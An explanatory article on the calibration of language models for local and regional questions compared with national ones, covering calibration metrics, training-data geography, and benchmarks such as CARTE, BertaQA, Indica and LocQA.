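# Calibration of Language Models on Local and Regional Questions Compared with National Ones

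## Calibration, and why place might affect it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will usually answer if asked who won the 2024 United States presidential election or who won the latest mayoral election in Anna, a small town in southern Illinois. If asked how sure it is, it will also give a number. Suppose it gives 90% for both answers. In each case, that should mean that about nine in ten of the answers the model gives at 90% are right. But the number may not mean the same thing for both, because news outlets all over the world reported the first result and very few reported the second.

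Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Similarly, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. A local question, such as one about the race for mayor of Anna, has an answer that concerns a town, county or similarly small area and appears mainly in reporting from there. A national question concerns a matter that a country's national media cover.

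### The terms and the scores

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Confidence is the probability a model gives that its answer is right. Researchers can read confidence from the probabilities the model computes for each piece of text it generates, or they can ask the model for it. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, showed each of two models a question and the answer it had just given, and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the answer was correct. The form of the request matters a good deal. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that when a model should have been unsure, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% of the time in a test of abstention, and 80% of the time when it had to give a number.

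Abstention means declining to answer or saying one does not know. It complicates comparisons between places because a refusal is neither right nor wrong. A model that declines 60 of 100 questions about small towns and gets 32 of the other 40 right is 80% accurate on the questions it answered and 32% accurate overall. If it was 80% confident in each of those 40 answers, it is perfectly calibrated on them.

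The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten groups, and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = (n₁/N) × |a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N) × |a₂ − c₂| + …

Here N is the number of answers, n₁ the number in the first group, a₁ the share of that group that is right and c₁ its average confidence. Suppose a model correctly names the winner of the presidential election at 0.9 confidence, wrongly names the mayor of Anna at 0.9, and correctly names the seat of Anna's county at 0.7. The two answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.4, and the single answer at 0.7 has a gap of 0.3. The ECE is therefore 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.3, or about 0.37. Three answers are far too few to measure calibration, since a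 single answer has an accuracy of either 0 or 1 and so cannot match a confidence of 0.7. Any small set of local questions has a milder form of this problem. The formula also drops the sign of each gap, so it does not separate overconfidence from underconfidence.

The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

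Brier score = [(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + …] / N

For the same three answers, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.81 and 0.09, and the score is about 0.30. A lower score is better, and a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25.

Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has two such pairs, one tied and one in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0.25. Kale notes that the AUROC can be high even when the ECE is poor. For instance, a model that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one ranks them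 perfectly but is far too confident in the wrong ones.

### Not knowing, and not knowing that one does not know

A model can know less about a place and still be well calibrated on questions about it. For example, a model that gets 90% of national questions right and only 30% of questions about small towns is calibrated on both if it gives every national question 90% confidence and every small-town question 30%.

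| | Confidence | Share right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National questions | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Local questions, confidence falls | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Local questions, confidence stays | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The model in the middle row is often wrong about towns, but its confidence is also low, so a user who sees 30% has good reason to call the town hall. The model in the bottom row is wrong just as often, but the user has no warning, which is the failure calibration research is concerned with.

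The Brier score is worse in the middle row than in the top row, although calibration is perfect in both. For a calibrated model that always states the same probability p, the expected score is p × (1 − p), which is largest when the model is right half the time. A worse Brier score on local questions may therefore be due only to missing knowledge.

Pooling local and national questions can hide miscalibration. If a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer, and is right on 90% of national questions and 70% of local ones, its expected calibration error (ECE) will be zero on a test with equal numbers of each, even though it is underconfident on national questions and overconfident on local ones.

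### From news coverage to recall

One reason to expect calibration to differ by place is that local news coverage is uneven. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's Medill School, counts 238 US counties with no locally based source of news. After this year's closures, a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois that includes Anna has essentially no local journalism across five counties. The national count rose by 26 in a year, the largest rise in at least five years, according to Medill's *Local news deserts skyrocket as newspaper closures escalate, even as startups emerge* (2026). Training text may still include the archives of closed newspapers, so the closures should matter most for questions about recent events.

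Developers train language models largely on web text, much of it from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The archive is skewed toward English, which made up 42.08% of one late-2025 release, while Russian, in second place, made up 6.48% (*Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work*, 2025). *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) reports that Portuguese, the fifth most spoken language in the world, accounts for about 2% of pages.

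Skew by place is harder to establish, since most web pages carry no reliable sign of where they belong. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to label 30.9 billion documents from two large training collections by region, using only web addresses, and succeeded for 25.61%. Even their most trusted labels matched the page's declared locale only 41.4% of the time, and none is more specific than a country. The limited evidence points the same way. Decoupes and Guille, in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, cite work that could locate 18.7% of Common Crawl documents and found urban, prosperous and English-speaking areas clearly overrepresented. *AboutMe* (2024) traced most of a sample of English-language websites to the United States and the United Kingdom. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*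 (2026) describes C4, a widely used English training collection, as leaning heavily toward Wikipedia, patents and US news such as the *New York Times*.

Whether a small outlet gets into the text at all depends partly on who collected it. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compares two archives of world news for the first half of 2023. Each held roughly 100 million articles, but they shared only 5.4% of their sources. One contained more than 92,000 pages from Nike, mostly product announcements and press releases.

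The link from training text to recall has the best evidence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted documents naming both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with ten thousand. The count is crude, since about 60% of the documents in a check of 300 held any relevant information. But two further tests suggest that training text does affect recall. Human annotators, who could read the source text, did best on the rare questions, so these were not simply harder. And when the researchers retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents, accuracy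 dropped sharply on questions that had once had many of them.

Newer work confirms the pattern and adds model size to it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. Recall rose with the amount published on the topic in 37 of the 38. For 16 models of known size they fitted

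quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters in the model, S the number of scholarly works on the topic and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The fitted values, α = 1.48 and β = 0.46, imply that making a model ten times larger helps recall about as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by 1,600. The shape of the curve matters too. Extra text makes most difference to topics that a model half knows, and little to those it knows thoroughly or not at all, so the gap between a city and a village should vary from model to model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 scholarly works. That contrast is extreme, since across all 24 topics this model showed almost no correlation between literature and recall. The study covers scholarly references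 only, and it is correlational.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) seriously qualifies the older account by separating facts a model has stored from facts it can produce on request. It counts a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. By this test, Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Asked directly, without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning first cut the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Much of what looks like ignorance of obscure facts is thus a failure to retrieve them, at least for facts in Wikipedia, though many local questions are about things Wikipedia doesn't cover.

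How well a fact is covered matters more than how famous the place is, and even famous places have many obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models recognised the names of prominent entities 73% of the time but their founding or opening years only 47% of the time. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened. Raw counts of mentions can also mislead when places differ in size. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times in the training text of the open model OLMo-2. Per inhabitant, Luxembourg is mentioned far more often. A place is thinly covered if it gets little reporting relative to what happens there, so the ratio of media attention to events is a better measure than a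 count of mentions.

*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested the effect of place directly by having models recommend hospitals from memory in 100 US metropolitan areas. The share of recommendations that matched a real provider was 44.3% in the largest third of those areas and 25.0% in the smallest third. These figures measure accuracy and don't show whether the models' confidence also differed between larger and smaller areas.

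### Two expectations about confidence

One view is that confidence falls along with knowledge, since a model that has seen a town's name only a few times should have some internal sign of that, which its confidence could reflect. The best support for this view comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which tested two small open models on about 12,000 factual questions and divided the wrong answers into two types. Some errors came from a learned but misleading association, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. Others had little connection to the subject, such as naming a city for a Brenda Johnston the model had no information about. Errors of this second type made up 94% of all answers about the least popular group of subjects. Detectors that read the model's internal states caught them well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in one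 of the models, but did little better than chance on errors from misleading associations, at 0.48 to 0.69. If questions about towns mostly produce the second type, the model's internal states contain the information needed to express warranted doubt, though its stated confidence may not reflect it.

The rival view is that the model is as confident on local questions as on national ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small set of components inside the model that respond little to whether the answer is correct and may impose a high default. Such a default would be the same for a question about Anna as for one about Washington. In multiple-choice tests, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found average confidence between about 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 0.45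 for obscure choices to 0.03 for famous ones. Because overconfidence was greatest for famous options, the result bears on local questions mainly where the model can fill a gap in its knowledge with a well-known name, as when someone asks about Paris, Illinois, and the model was trained on a great deal of text about Paris, France.

So each expectation may hold for different local questions. A model might have low confidence about an isolated town with an unusual name, but answer a question about a suburb of a famous city confidently and wrongly. Kale, whose study included local questions in the Indian language Marathi, considers a related issue, whether calibration depends on the language of a question or on the knowledge available to answer it. The two expectations imply different scores. If confidence falls with knowledge, accuracy on local questions will drop while the ECE stays close to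 its national level. If a model that is well calibrated on national questions keeps the same confidence on local ones, the ECE will rise by roughly as much as accuracy falls.

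## Deciding which questions count as local

To see whether a model's confidence falls along with its knowledge, a tester needs a set of local questions and a set of national ones. Sorting questions into these sets is hard because some local subjects are widely covered. The mayor of New York City governs a single municipality, but newspapers on every continent write about him, so a question about him is a poor test of what a model does when it has read little. There are at least four ways to separate local questions from national ones, and the choice can change a study's results.

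### Four definitions

The simplest rule sorts questions by administrative level. A question is local if its answer concerns a town or county, regional if it concerns a state or province, and national if it concerns the whole country. Official boundaries make this rule easy to apply. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), a set of questions about US counties, uses counties partly because they are the smallest units with consistently reported social and economic statistics. But a place's administrative level is a weak guide to how much people write about it. Los Angeles County, for example, has more residents than most US states.

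The US Department of Agriculture gives every county a rural-urban code from 1 to 9. Counties in metropolitan areas get 1 to 3, depending on the area's population, and the rest get 4 to 9, depending on the size of their towns and whether they border a metropolitan area. Gao and colleagues call codes 1 to 3 urban, 4 to 6 suburban and 7 to 9 rural. The suburban label is a little misleading, since those counties all lie outside metropolitan areas, while the suburbs of Chicago have code 1. Each code also applies to a whole county. Needles, a small desert town on California's border with Arizona, counts as urban because its county, San Bernardino, belongs to a metropolitan area of more than four million people.

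A third approach is to look at the reach of the outlet that reported the fact. A question is local if only a county weekly printed the answer, and national if national newspapers did. This comes closer to measuring how much training text contains the answer, which is what should affect a model. It is also harder to apply, because an outlet's address may not match its audience and national outlets often pick up local stories. The tester therefore has to look for the outlet with the widest reach that carried the fact, not just note where the question came from.

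The last definition measures how thinly a place is covered by the amount of coverage per event. More than a thousand trains derail in the United States each year, and few of these accidents get any attention outside the immediate area. Events are hard to count because many event databases are built from news reports, so a town without a newspaper will seem to have few events.

Under two of the four definitions, the question of who was mayor of East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 falls into a different category from the same question about February 2013. A freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed there in February 2023, and television networks interviewed the mayor for weeks.

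| Definition | Mayor in February 2023 | Mayor in February 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative level | Local (a village) | Local (a village) |
| Rural-urban code | Middle group (a county bordering a metropolitan area) | Middle group |
| Reach of the outlet | National | Local |
| Coverage per event | Heavily covered | Thinly covered |

A definition that requires both a small area and mainly local reporting excludes the 2023 question and keeps the 2013 one. That seems right for a test of calibration, because a model has probably seen the 2023 mayor's name many times.

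### Questions from newspapers and from social media

Even with one definition, the result can depend on where the questions come from. Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, tested models on more than 12,000 questions drawn from census data, local news and social media. The models did better on urban places than on rural ones when the questions came from news, but worse when they came from social media, where the models struggled with the slang and complex conversations of urban places.

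Gao and Thebault-Spieker's explanation is that models have too little data about rural places and too little precision about heavily documented cities. Another possibility is that the questions differ in difficulty. A busy city forum has more in-jokes and disputes than a quiet rural one, so questions written from it may be harder regardless of how well the model knows the city. The study also found poor calibration on the census-type questions, but the contrast between urban and rural places was in answer quality, not calibration.

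One advantage of social media is that they come closer to what residents know. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025), people judged how authentically local a piece of writing seemed, and they often found that model responses felt researched and lacked the personal anecdotes of someone who lives there. By this standard, being local depends more on relationships and belonging than on facts. This standard is reasonable but hard to use for calibration, because a feeling of belonging has no correct answer against which to check a stated probability.

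### Regions of France

*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by administrative region. The benchmark covers the 13 regions of European France and includes some questions about the country as a whole. It was first released in June 2026 with 2,431 multiple-choice questions in French and has since been expanded to 3,132. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote the questions from documents the researchers selected. Every question includes an "I don't know" option, which the better models rarely chose.

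The table gives the average accuracy of 32 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on the expanded version, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Questions about | Number of questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| France as a whole | 141 | 68.0% |
| Île-de-France (the Paris region) | 324 | 63.5% |
| Corsica | 107 | 60.2% |
| Grand Est | 246 | 59.2% |
| Brittany | 200 | 57.3% |
| Hauts-de-France | 190 | 57.3% |
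| Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes | 327 | 54.5% |
| Bourgogne-Franche-Comté | 329 | 54.4% |
| Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur | 331 | 54.3% |
| Normandy | 204 | 53.1% |
| Nouvelle-Aquitaine | 240 | 53.1% |
| Pays de la Loire | 144 | 52.8% |
| Occitanie | 212 | 51.9% |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 137 | 51.7% |

The models answered national questions most accurately, followed by questions about the capital region. Neither population nor distance from Paris explains the rest of the order very well. Corsica has the fewest inhabitants but comes second among the regions, perhaps because its language and history have attracted so many writers. Centre-Val de Loire comes last even though it borders the Paris region. The differences in the lower half of the table are too small to mean much, because chance alone can move a single model's accuracy on 137 questions by about eight points in either direction.

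The gap between national and regional questions is larger than that, about 12 points on average, but some of it may come from subject matter. Institutions and governance, which the models knew best, account for 18% of the national questions and only 6% of the regional ones. History and heritage, one of their weaker subjects, accounts for 8% of the national questions and 20% of the regional ones. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues attribute the order of the regions to coverage in the training data, because the order is similar across three families of models. That is plausible, but the order would also be similar if some regions simply got harder questions.

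Averaging over models also understates the gap for the better ones. Two of the 32 were close to guessing, so they could not show much difference between places. Luciole-23B-Instruct, the most accurate of the 32, got 88.7% of the national questions right and 65.0% of those about Centre-Val de Loire. Gemini 3 Flash did much better on the June version, with 95.3% on national questions, 98.8% on Corsica and 83.9% on Pays de la Loire, though it had an advantage because it wrote the questions. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models were less confident about the regions they knew less well.

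A question can name a region and still test only general knowledge. One of the easy items asks which forest in Ille-et-Vilaine, a part of Brittany, legend connects with Merlin's tomb. The answer is Brocéliande, which is famous well beyond Brittany. A harder item asks which industry was overrepresented among mid-sized firms around the town of Oyonnax in 2011. The answer is plastics, which few people outside the area would know. For the expanded version, the researchers had a language model rate how regional each question was, using two tests. A question is probably not strongly regional if it would stay valid and keep the same answer with another region's name substituted. It also gets a lower rating if someone could answer it from general knowledge about France. The Brocéliande question arguably fails this second test, though it passes the first.

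### Whether a national answer exists

Comparing regional questions with national ones assumes that the national ones have a single answer. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested this for everyday customs in India with a benchmark called Indica. They put 611 questions to five people from each of five regions (North, South, East, West and Central) and accepted an answer for a region when at least four of its five people agreed. That left 515 questions with an accepted answer in at least one region. All five regions had an accepted answer for 132 questions, and the five answers matched for 52 of these (39.4%). For example, people said shops most often offer discounts at Diwali in the North, West and Central regions, at Diwali and Pongal in the South, and at Durga Puja in the East.

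The exact percentage depends on a strict rule. The researchers counted it as disagreement when people in one region named silk as the auspicious fabric for celebrations and people in another named silk and cotton. Five people are also a small sample for a region with tens or hundreds of millions of inhabitants. On the other hand, five regions may be too few to show all the variation. In the East, four out of five people agreed on an answer for only 53.6% of the 515 questions.

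The eight models in the study tended to treat some regions as the norm. In one test, the researchers left the region out of the question and offered the regional answers as options. The models chose the answers of Central and North India 30 to 40% more often than an even choice would produce. When a question named the region, 13.4% to 20.9% of answers were fully correct, depending on the model, and most of the rest were partly correct. These results measure accuracy, but they point to a problem for measuring calibration, because a question about "India" may look national while its accepted answer comes from one region. A model that gives Diwali as the discount season with 90% confidence could look well calibrated or badly overconfident, depending on which region's answer the tester accepted.

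### How averages hide place

An overall score is an average across whichever places the questions concern. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) presents 9,045 questions drawn from Wikipedia tables, each with a list as its answer, such as the awards a film has won. The questions span more than 60 countries, but 78% concern North America. The 34 models tested generally did best on questions about South America, North America and Europe, and worst on those about Africa and Asia.

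The overall score depends mostly on the North American questions, which make up 78% of the total. Suppose a model scores 40 on those questions and 20 on all others. Its overall score is 0.78 × 40 + 0.22 × 20, or 35.6. Doubling its score on the rest of the world would add 4.4 points, but so would raising its North American score from 40 to just under 46. In CARTE, by contrast, only 4.5% of the questions are about France as a whole, so the overall score mostly measures performance on regional questions.

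A breakdown by continent doesn't separate local questions from national ones within the same continent. *ListQA*'s instructions to question writers give the example of asking which Flying Star Cafe locations opened from 2000 to 2024. The chain is based in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and most of the reporting on it probably comes from there. A breakdown by continent would group this question with ones about the Academy Awards under North America, where the models do well.

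### Choices to record before collecting questions

Four definitions and three kinds of source give twelve possible comparisons, and a tester who tries them all will probably find a calibration gap in at least one. To guard against this, the tester should write down the choices before making any comparisons, including the definition that decides which questions count as local and the edition of the boundaries or codes it relies on. The tester should also label each question under the other three definitions so that others can re-sort them. If the definition depends on reporting, the tester also needs a cutoff, such as no article in any national newspaper, and a list of outlets to search.

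Testers also need a rule for deciding which place a question's label refers to. One of the hard questions in CARTE asks which territory, annexed in 1768, kept using Italian in its notarial records until the mid-nineteenth century. The answer is Corsica, but the question names no region, so a tester could file it under Corsica or treat it as a question about French history. Questions about customs also need a rule for who decides the right answer and how many people must agree, as there was in Indica.

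Rules for discarding questions can bias a test. For the June version of CARTE, the researchers dropped every question that seven models had all answered wrongly, assuming that most of these were faulty. Some surely were, but the rule also removes sound questions about the most obscure facts, on which a model is most likely to be confident and wrong. Checking each suspect question against its source by hand takes longer but avoids this bias. The tester should also set a minimum number of questions per place and decide how much each place counts in the average. Weighting by the number of questions favors the places that were easiest to write about, usually those with the most coverage.

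## Separating a question's language from the place it is about

People in many thinly covered places speak a language other than English, so testers often write local questions in that language. If a model gets a Basque question about a Basque village wrong, it may know little about the village, read Basque poorly, or both. The cause matters to users because asking in English can get around a model's poor Basque but not its missing knowledge.

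Many tests don't separate the effect of a question's language from the effect of the place it is about. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, collected 1,064 questions about customs, history and language in 11 language groups and put each one to the models in its original language. GPT-5.5 got 55.1% of them right. Since the Thai questions all concern Thai culture, for example, that score mixes the effects of language and place. Translating an English test into Thai has a different problem, because the subjects stay mostly Western.

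### Two languages and two subjects

Researchers can separate the effects of language and place by asking questions about both general and local subjects, each in English and in the local language. Comparing answers to the same questions across languages shows the effect of language, and comparing general with local questions within one language shows the effect of place, provided the two sets are otherwise alike.

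*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) separates a question's language from the place it is about, using 4,756 trivia questions written in Basque, which professionals translated into English. Half are about general subjects, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. The others are about the Basque Country, a region of Spain and France, such as where Julian Retegi, a champion of the ball game pelota, was born. Each question has three options, so random guessing gets about 33% right. The table shows the share of right answers for two models of the time, and for one of them after further training on Basque text.

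| Model | General, English | General, Basque | Local, English | Local, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 89.2% | 72.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.7% | 54.2% | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, further trained in Basque | 73.6% | 72.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, place mattered far more than language. Its accuracy was about 20 points lower on local questions than on general ones in either language, but only two or three points lower in Basque than in English. Llama 2 was weak on both local questions and Basque. Its gap between general and local questions was smaller in Basque than in English only because it did so badly on everything in Basque. The smallest Llama 2 model got 37.1% of general questions and 34.9% of local ones right in Basque, barely better than guessing. A tester who saw only those two scores might wrongly conclude that place hardly matters.

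The further training used publicly available Basque text, the largest part of it news. The training raised accuracy on local questions by about 13 points even when the questions were in English, so the model could use facts it had read in Basque to answer in another language. Accuracy on general questions in English fell by about 4 points. This is good evidence that the local gap depends on what a model has read, although it comes from one region and one family of models.

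Etxaniz and colleagues also tested the further-trained model on Basque questions machine-translated into English. Its accuracy fell by 18.6 points on local questions and 6.8 points on general ones. On the professional English version of the local questions, it fell by only about 2 points. Errors in machine translation can therefore make a model seem to know less about a place than it does.

### Estimating language skill apart from local knowledge

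Later studies disagreed about which language works better for local questions. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, gave eight models everyday questions, such as the age at which children start preschool in a given country. Compared with English, the models did 8.8 points better in Chinese on questions about China and 15.7 points better in Indonesian on questions about Indonesia, but about one point worse in Persian on questions about Iran. In *CulturALL* (2026), translating questions from local languages into English lowered accuracy by 8.08 points, to 36.40%. But in BertaQA, nearly every model did worse in Basque than in English, even on Basque subjects.

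Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Masked Advantage* that models read English better but may recall local facts more easily in the language in which they learned them. These effects work in opposite directions, so a raw comparison between languages shows only which is larger. To estimate them separately, the researchers tested 79 models on general and local multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, each paired with a place.

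They used the one-parameter item response model, which comes from educational testing. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

chance of a right answer = σ(θ − b)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which equals 50% when ability equals difficulty. Each model has four abilities, one for each combination of subject and language, while each question has the same difficulty in every language. Difficulty therefore cancels out in comparisons between languages on the same questions.

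GPT-4 Turbo's results in the table above can serve as a rough example, if we treat all the questions in a set as equally hard. The gap θ − b is then the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

- On general questions, 91.7% in English is 2.40 and 89.2% in Basque is 2.11, a change of −0.29.
- On local questions, 72.2% in English is 0.95 and 69.5% in Basque is 0.82, a change of −0.13.
- The difference between the two changes, −0.13 − (−0.29), is +0.16.

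Zhang and colleagues call these three numbers the global gap, the local gap and the knowledge gap. The global gap measures how much worse the model handles the language in general. The knowledge gap is the local gap minus the global gap. Here it is slightly positive, so asking in Basque gave some advantage on Basque subjects even though the raw scores were lower in Basque.

Models are better at English. The global gap was negative for every model in every language, with a mean of −0.79. A gap of that size would cut a 75% chance of a right answer to about 58%. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. The table shows average gaps for languages grouped by how much text and other material exists in them, from least to most.

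| Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The language handicap shrinks as the amount of material grows, but the knowledge gap doesn't change in any clear way. When the handicap is small enough, the local advantage shows up in raw accuracy. This happened for French and Chinese, and for most languages when the researchers tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testing such models only in English may therefore understate what they know about a place.

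Chinese-built models had an average knowledge gap of 1.44 in Chinese, against 0.74 for other models. Further training on one language had less consistent effects. All five models with such training did better on local questions in that language than in English. However, their knowledge gap was larger than that of general models only for Greek and Polish, and it was slightly smaller for Persian and Arabic.

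Translation and guessing both give reason to doubt the size of the knowledge gap. The general questions were written in English and translated into the local language, while the local questions were written in the local language and translated into English by a model. If every translation loses a little, each set will favor its original language, which would produce a positive knowledge gap even if models recalled local facts equally well in both. Native speakers removed poor translations, but small losses may remain. Guessing matters because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so poor language skills barely lower its score on very hard questions. The one-parameter model has no term for guessing, so it will overstate the knowledge gap if the local questions are harder.

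BertaQA helps check the first problem because both its local and general question sets were originally in Basque. The further-trained Llama 2 still did better in Basque on local questions and better in English on general ones, though by only one to two points. Translation losses alone can't explain this pattern. Some of the local sets in the study of 13 languages are also small, with 73 questions for Japanese and 75 for Polish.

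### Questions that leave the place out

Zhang and colleagues named the country in every local question. People often leave it out, and a model must then assume a place. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested which place models assume. They wrote 44 questions about facts that vary by country, such as the emergency telephone number, the retirement age and the shape of a stop sign. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and recorded the answers for 49 locales, each a country paired with one of its languages. The test, LocQA, has 2,156 questions with answers.

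A model can default to a particular country in two ways. It can carry a default from one language into another, as when someone asks in Korean for the international dialling code and the model includes the code for the United States. It can also favor one country among those that share a language, as when someone asks in Spanish for the emergency number and the model gives Mexico's but not Spain's.

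Counting American answers isn't enough to measure the first kind, because some are also right elsewhere. The legal drinking age is 21 in Indonesia too, for example. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtracted the share of American answers one would expect from such overlaps:

US default = share of responses that include the American answer − share expected from overlap

Across 32 models and the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%, for an average default of 0.24. The default ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3, a small open model, to 0.42 for Grok 4. It was 0.30 for questions about government and infrastructure, but only 0.05 for questions about law.

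To measure the second kind, the researchers divided each country's share of the matching answers by the share it would have if the model favored no country. A ratio above 1 means the country is overrepresented. The same countries tended to come out ahead in most models:

| Language of the question | Overrepresented | Underrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | United States, Spain, Mexico, Argentina | Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua, El Salvador |
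| English | United States | South Africa, New Zealand, Australia |
| French | France | Haiti, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali |

Larger populations of speakers had higher ratios, by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase. But population explained only 41% of the variation, and Ireland isn't among the underrepresented countries even though it has far fewer English speakers than Australia.

The US default rate overstates how often users receive a wrong answer. In 17.5% of responses, the models gave the right local answer and added the American one. In another 8.7%, several answers were valid and the models chose the one that matched the American answer, such as 911 in reply to a question in Spanish. They replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5% of responses. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, increased the US default and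 reduced the favoritism within languages. The tuned models listed more answers and usually included an American one.

Models still sometimes gave the American answer when the question named another country. More accurate models made fewer mistakes on these questions, but a larger share of their mistakes were the American answer. The language model used as a judge found no usable answer in 18.2% of responses, ranging from 11.3% in English to 27.8% in Hebrew, so some of the differences between languages may come from how often models give a usable answer. In a check of 80 judgments, humans agreed with the judge 92% of the time.

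Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, found a different default in Chinese. They gave seven models 60 topics, such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of the English responses and China's in 53.3% of the Chinese ones. American-built models almost never used American rules when the prompt was in Chinese. This seems to conflict with LocQA, but Wang and Suresh recorded only the main country in each response, whereas LocQA also counted American answers that models listed alongside the right one. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that the language of an advice-seeking question also changes the cultural setting of the answer.

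When told to give a single answer, American-built models committed to one country's rules in 75.6% of responses, compared with 37.1% without that instruction. Most calibration tests also ask for one answer, with a probability, so they may push models toward a default place more often than ordinary conversation does.

Translation can also change what a question refers to. For *XLQA*, Roh, Ju and Lee (2025) translated 3,000 English questions into seven other languages and had GPT-4.1 search the web for an answer suited to each language. The Korean version of a question about how long the Twin Towers took to build led GPT-4.1 to the LG Twin Towers in Seoul. For 2,356 questions, the answer in at least one language conflicted with the English one. That count is probably too high, since the examples include a question about who won *America's Got Talent* in 2015, which has the same answer everywhere.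 GPT-4.1 scored far above the other four models, but the comparison is unfair because GPT-4.1 had written the reference answers.

Still, one result from the study is useful for designing tests. When Roh and colleagues told Qwen 3 to consider the place associated with the language, its average score for overlap with the reference answer rose from 23.5 to 33.0 out of 100. The score rose by 25 points in Japanese but did not rise in Hebrew.

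### How language and default places affect calibration

Most of these results concern accuracy, but a few studies measured confidence across languages. *MlingConf* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five languages on general questions and on questions about places where people speak them. On general questions, GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.23 in English and 0.30 to 0.41 in the other four languages. On questions about a particular place, both accuracy and confidence estimates were best in the local language. But GPT-4 wrote the place questions, so they probably leave out the obscure facts that matter most for local calibration.

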